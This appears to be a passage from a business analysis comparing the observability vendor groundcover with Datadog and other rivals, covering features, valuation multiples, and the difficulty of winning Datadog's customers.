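Smaller vendors also let customers keep observability data in their own cloud. Kloudfuse runs a platform for logs, metrics and traces inside the customer's private network, and SigNoz offers a bring-your-own-cloud version of its product. Coralogix first processes the data in Coralogix's cloud, but then stores and searches it in the customer's object storage.

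### Is groundcover "the only company"?

One Peak's David Klein says only groundcover has built the architecture AI needs. For that to be true, groundcover's design would have to be both unique and necessary for AI.

Competitors offer each of groundcover's main features. New Relic collects data through the kernel, Kloudfuse keeps all three kinds of telemetry in the customer's cloud, and Datadog has an agent that investigates faults. But groundcover may well be the only vendor that combines its own kernel sensor with managed storage in the customer's account and a flat price per host. That combination is a good reason for some companies to buy it, but saying that only groundcover offers it is a much smaller claim than Klein's.

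The companies that build AI are among Datadog's best customers, which makes it even harder to argue that AI requires this design. In August, Datadog counted more than 750 AI customers. Thirty-one of them spent more than $1 million a year, including eight that spent more than $10 million, so those 31 together pay at least $103 million a year. Datadog says all of the "top 10 AI leaders" are customers, though it doesn't name them. In the second quarter, two young AI labs also signed contracts worth at least $1 million a year each, and they use Datadog to monitor their training runs. These firms have the money and the engineers to use almost any design.

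Some of them may stay with Datadog because they chose it years ago and moving is a nuisance, but the two young labs had no such history. AI agents also seem able to use Datadog's data where it is. Their requests to Datadog through MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools, grew more than 22-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. That figure measures only how often agents made requests. More complete data might have given them better answers, but nobody has published a test showing that it would.

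Datadog is also training its own models. Scout 1.0, its first specialized model for investigating production faults, now powers its investigation agent and is available as a preview. Datadog says Scout matches the performance of frontier models, the most capable general models, at a fraction of the cost, but the release includes no accuracy figures or prices to support this. The claim matters if true, because frequent investigations with an expensive model can cost more than groundcover's whole fee.

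groundcover takes the opposite approach and uses general models from the customer's cloud provider. It can adopt a better model when one comes out, without paying to train it. General models have been improving so fast that a specialized one could lose its advantage within months, although Datadog could then retrain Scout or go back to a general model. Scout is a useful way to cut costs, but it probably isn't a lasting barrier to competitors.

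### The other rivals

Datadog is the rival that groundcover talks about most, but a company unhappy with its Datadog bill has plenty of other places to go:

| Rival | What it offers | Owner or value |
|---|---|---|
| Chronosphere | Monitoring for large cloud systems, with tools to cut the volume of data | Palo Alto Networks bought it for $3.35 billion |
| Observe | Telemetry stored and searched in Snowflake's database | Snowflake bought it |
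| Dynatrace | A broad platform for large companies | Listed, about $13.2 billion |
| Elastic | A search engine that also handles logs and other telemetry | Listed, about $9.3 billion |
| Grafana Labs | Open-source dashboards and databases, and a hosted version | Private |
| Honeycomb | Fast searches of highly detailed events | Private |
| LangChain | Tools for building AI agents and tracing what they do | Private, $3 billion |
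| Traversal | AI agents that investigate outages | Private, $1 billion |

Chronosphere helps customers find and discard data that nobody uses, while groundcover tries to make keeping the data affordable. Chronosphere's new owner, Palo Alto Networks, is one of the largest security companies, so Chronosphere can now sell to thousands of businesses that already buy Palo Alto's products. Snowflake can likewise offer Observe to its existing customers. Observe's pitch also overlaps with groundcover's, because a company that already keeps its business data in Snowflake can store its telemetry there too.

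Avoiding code changes, another of groundcover's selling points, isn't new to Dynatrace's customers, because Dynatrace's software has long been able to instrument many applications automatically. Dynatrace is also moving into AI model monitoring through a deal for Arize, which specializes in it. According to Lange, Dynatrace cut its earnings-per-share forecast because of the new shares involved in the deal.

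Honeycomb handles cardinality differently by charging for the number of events, however many details each one contains. A shop could therefore add a currency or customer ID to its events without paying for every combination. Grafana Labs probably appeals most to engineers who want to keep control of the software, since they can run the open-source versions themselves and buy the hosted version later.

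LangChain and Traversal each compete with only part of groundcover's product, but groundcover cites that part to justify raising $100 million. Developers who build an agent with LangChain's tools can trace it with LangChain's monitoring product, which already identifies the agent's steps. groundcover's kernel sensor can't join those steps into one trace without extra instrumentation.

Traversal is a bigger problem for groundcover's argument about AI, because its agents use the data in a company's existing monitoring tools. If they can find most faults using Datadog's data, a company that mainly wants AI to investigate faults has little reason to replace Datadog first. Traversal's $1 billion valuation, twice groundcover's, shows that some investors think this approach will work.

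### What do investors pay for a dollar of revenue?

Investors value groundcover at roughly 10 to 25 times its revenue, depending on where in "tens of millions" that revenue lies. Here is how that compares with the rivals for which there are figures:

| Company | Value | Yearly revenue | Multiple | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| groundcover, July 2026 | $0.5 billion | $20 to $50 million | 10 to 25 | ARR tripled |
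| Chronosphere, November 2025 | $3.35 billion | $160 million (ARR) | 21 | More than doubled |
| Datadog, November 2026 | $67.7 billion | $4.8 billion | 14 | 35% |
| Dynatrace, November 2026 | $13.2 billion | about $2.3 billion | 6 | 17% |
| Elastic, November 2026 | $9.3 billion | about $1.9 billion | 5 | 15% |

Palo Alto Networks gave Chronosphere's ARR and growth when it announced the purchase. For the listed companies, revenue is the latest quarter's multiplied by four. The Dynatrace and Elastic figures are estimates that apply the growth rates in Lange to the quarterly revenue each company reported in 2025. Datadog's value is its post-results share price multiplied by its average share count in the third quarter. Lange gives a lower value of $63.4 billion, which would make the multiple 13.

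The multiples mostly reflect growth, and groundcover doesn't look overpriced given how fast it is growing. If its revenue triples again, its $500 million valuation will be only 3 to 8 times revenue. Datadog's multiple would fall from 14 to about 11 if its revenue grew by 30%. However, Datadog is fairly likely to grow that much for another year, while another tripling at groundcover is far from certain.

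The two prices also measure different things. Datadog's shareholders can sell on any trading day, and they own part of a business that produced $251 million of free cash flow in three months and has $5.2 billion in cash and securities. groundcover's investors can't easily sell, probably own part of a loss-making business, and may hold shares with special protections. Their price comes from one negotiation in July. Palo Alto's price for Chronosphere differs from both, because a buyer usually pays extra for control of a whole company.

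A listed company's multiple can also change quickly. A week before its results, Datadog was worth about 21 times its revenue by the same method, the same multiple as Chronosphere. Groundcover would have looked cheap in a comparison made then.

Datadog's revenue includes what customers pay to store and process their data, while groundcover's customers pay their cloud provider for that. groundcover also charges less. If the company with 200 hosts switched, Datadog would lose $25,400 a month at list prices with 10% of its logs indexed, or $117,200 with all of them indexed, while groundcover would gain $6,000 a month. groundcover could therefore take a large share of Datadog's customers and still be a much smaller company.

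### How hard is it to win a Datadog customer?

According to groundcover, more than half of its customers are moving wholly or partly away from Datadog. groundcover has a little over 250 paying customers, so that is at least 125 companies. Datadog had 33,400 customers at the end of June, and it would lose less than half a percent of them even if all of those companies left completely.

There is still plenty of business for groundcover to win. Datadog's retention figures are consistent with losing 3 to 5% of its revenue a year to departing customers. At its current yearly revenue of $4.8 billion, that would be roughly $140 million to $240 million, more than groundcover's entire revenue. Customers that move only their logs and keep the rest with Datadog may not count as departures. groundcover has to compete for this revenue with every other company in the table of rivals, and with open-source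 software that customers run themselves.

Many of Datadog's customers would find it hard to leave. At the end of June, 37% used six or more of its products and 13% used ten or more. One American health insurer is expanding to 19 products, including security monitoring and a tool that records how people use its website. groundcover could replace some of these, but the insurer would have to find other vendors for the rest or keep paying Datadog for them. If it kept those with Datadog, it would lose some of the convenience of using one vendor and probably some of its discount.

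The easier targets are the 42% of Datadog's customers, about 14,000 companies, that use three products or fewer. Even they would have to rebuild dashboards and alerts, as TRM Labs did with more than 100 dashboards, and their engineers would need time to learn a new tool that they may not use seriously until an outage. groundcover makes switching easier by accepting traces from Datadog's software, so customers don't have to instrument their services again. Customers can also run both systems side by side for a month or two, though they would have to pay for both.

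Sales reach is probably groundcover's biggest disadvantage. Datadog spent $303 million on sales and marketing in the third quarter, so groundcover's $100 million would cover about 30 days of that spending, or less than three weeks of Datadog's research and development. A small company doesn't need to match these sums, since it sells fewer products and can concentrate on customers with high bills. But many companies will hear from Datadog several times before they hear from groundcover.

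Datadog can also cut its price for a customer that is about to leave. Matching groundcover's prices for everyone would be expensive, but a 40% discount for one company costs Datadog little and may be enough to keep it. Some companies will therefore ask groundcover for a quote mainly to show it to Datadog. groundcover is most likely to win customers for whom Datadog would still be much more expensive after a large discount. These are companies that have a lot of searchable logs on each host, trace most hosts and use few of Datadog's other products.
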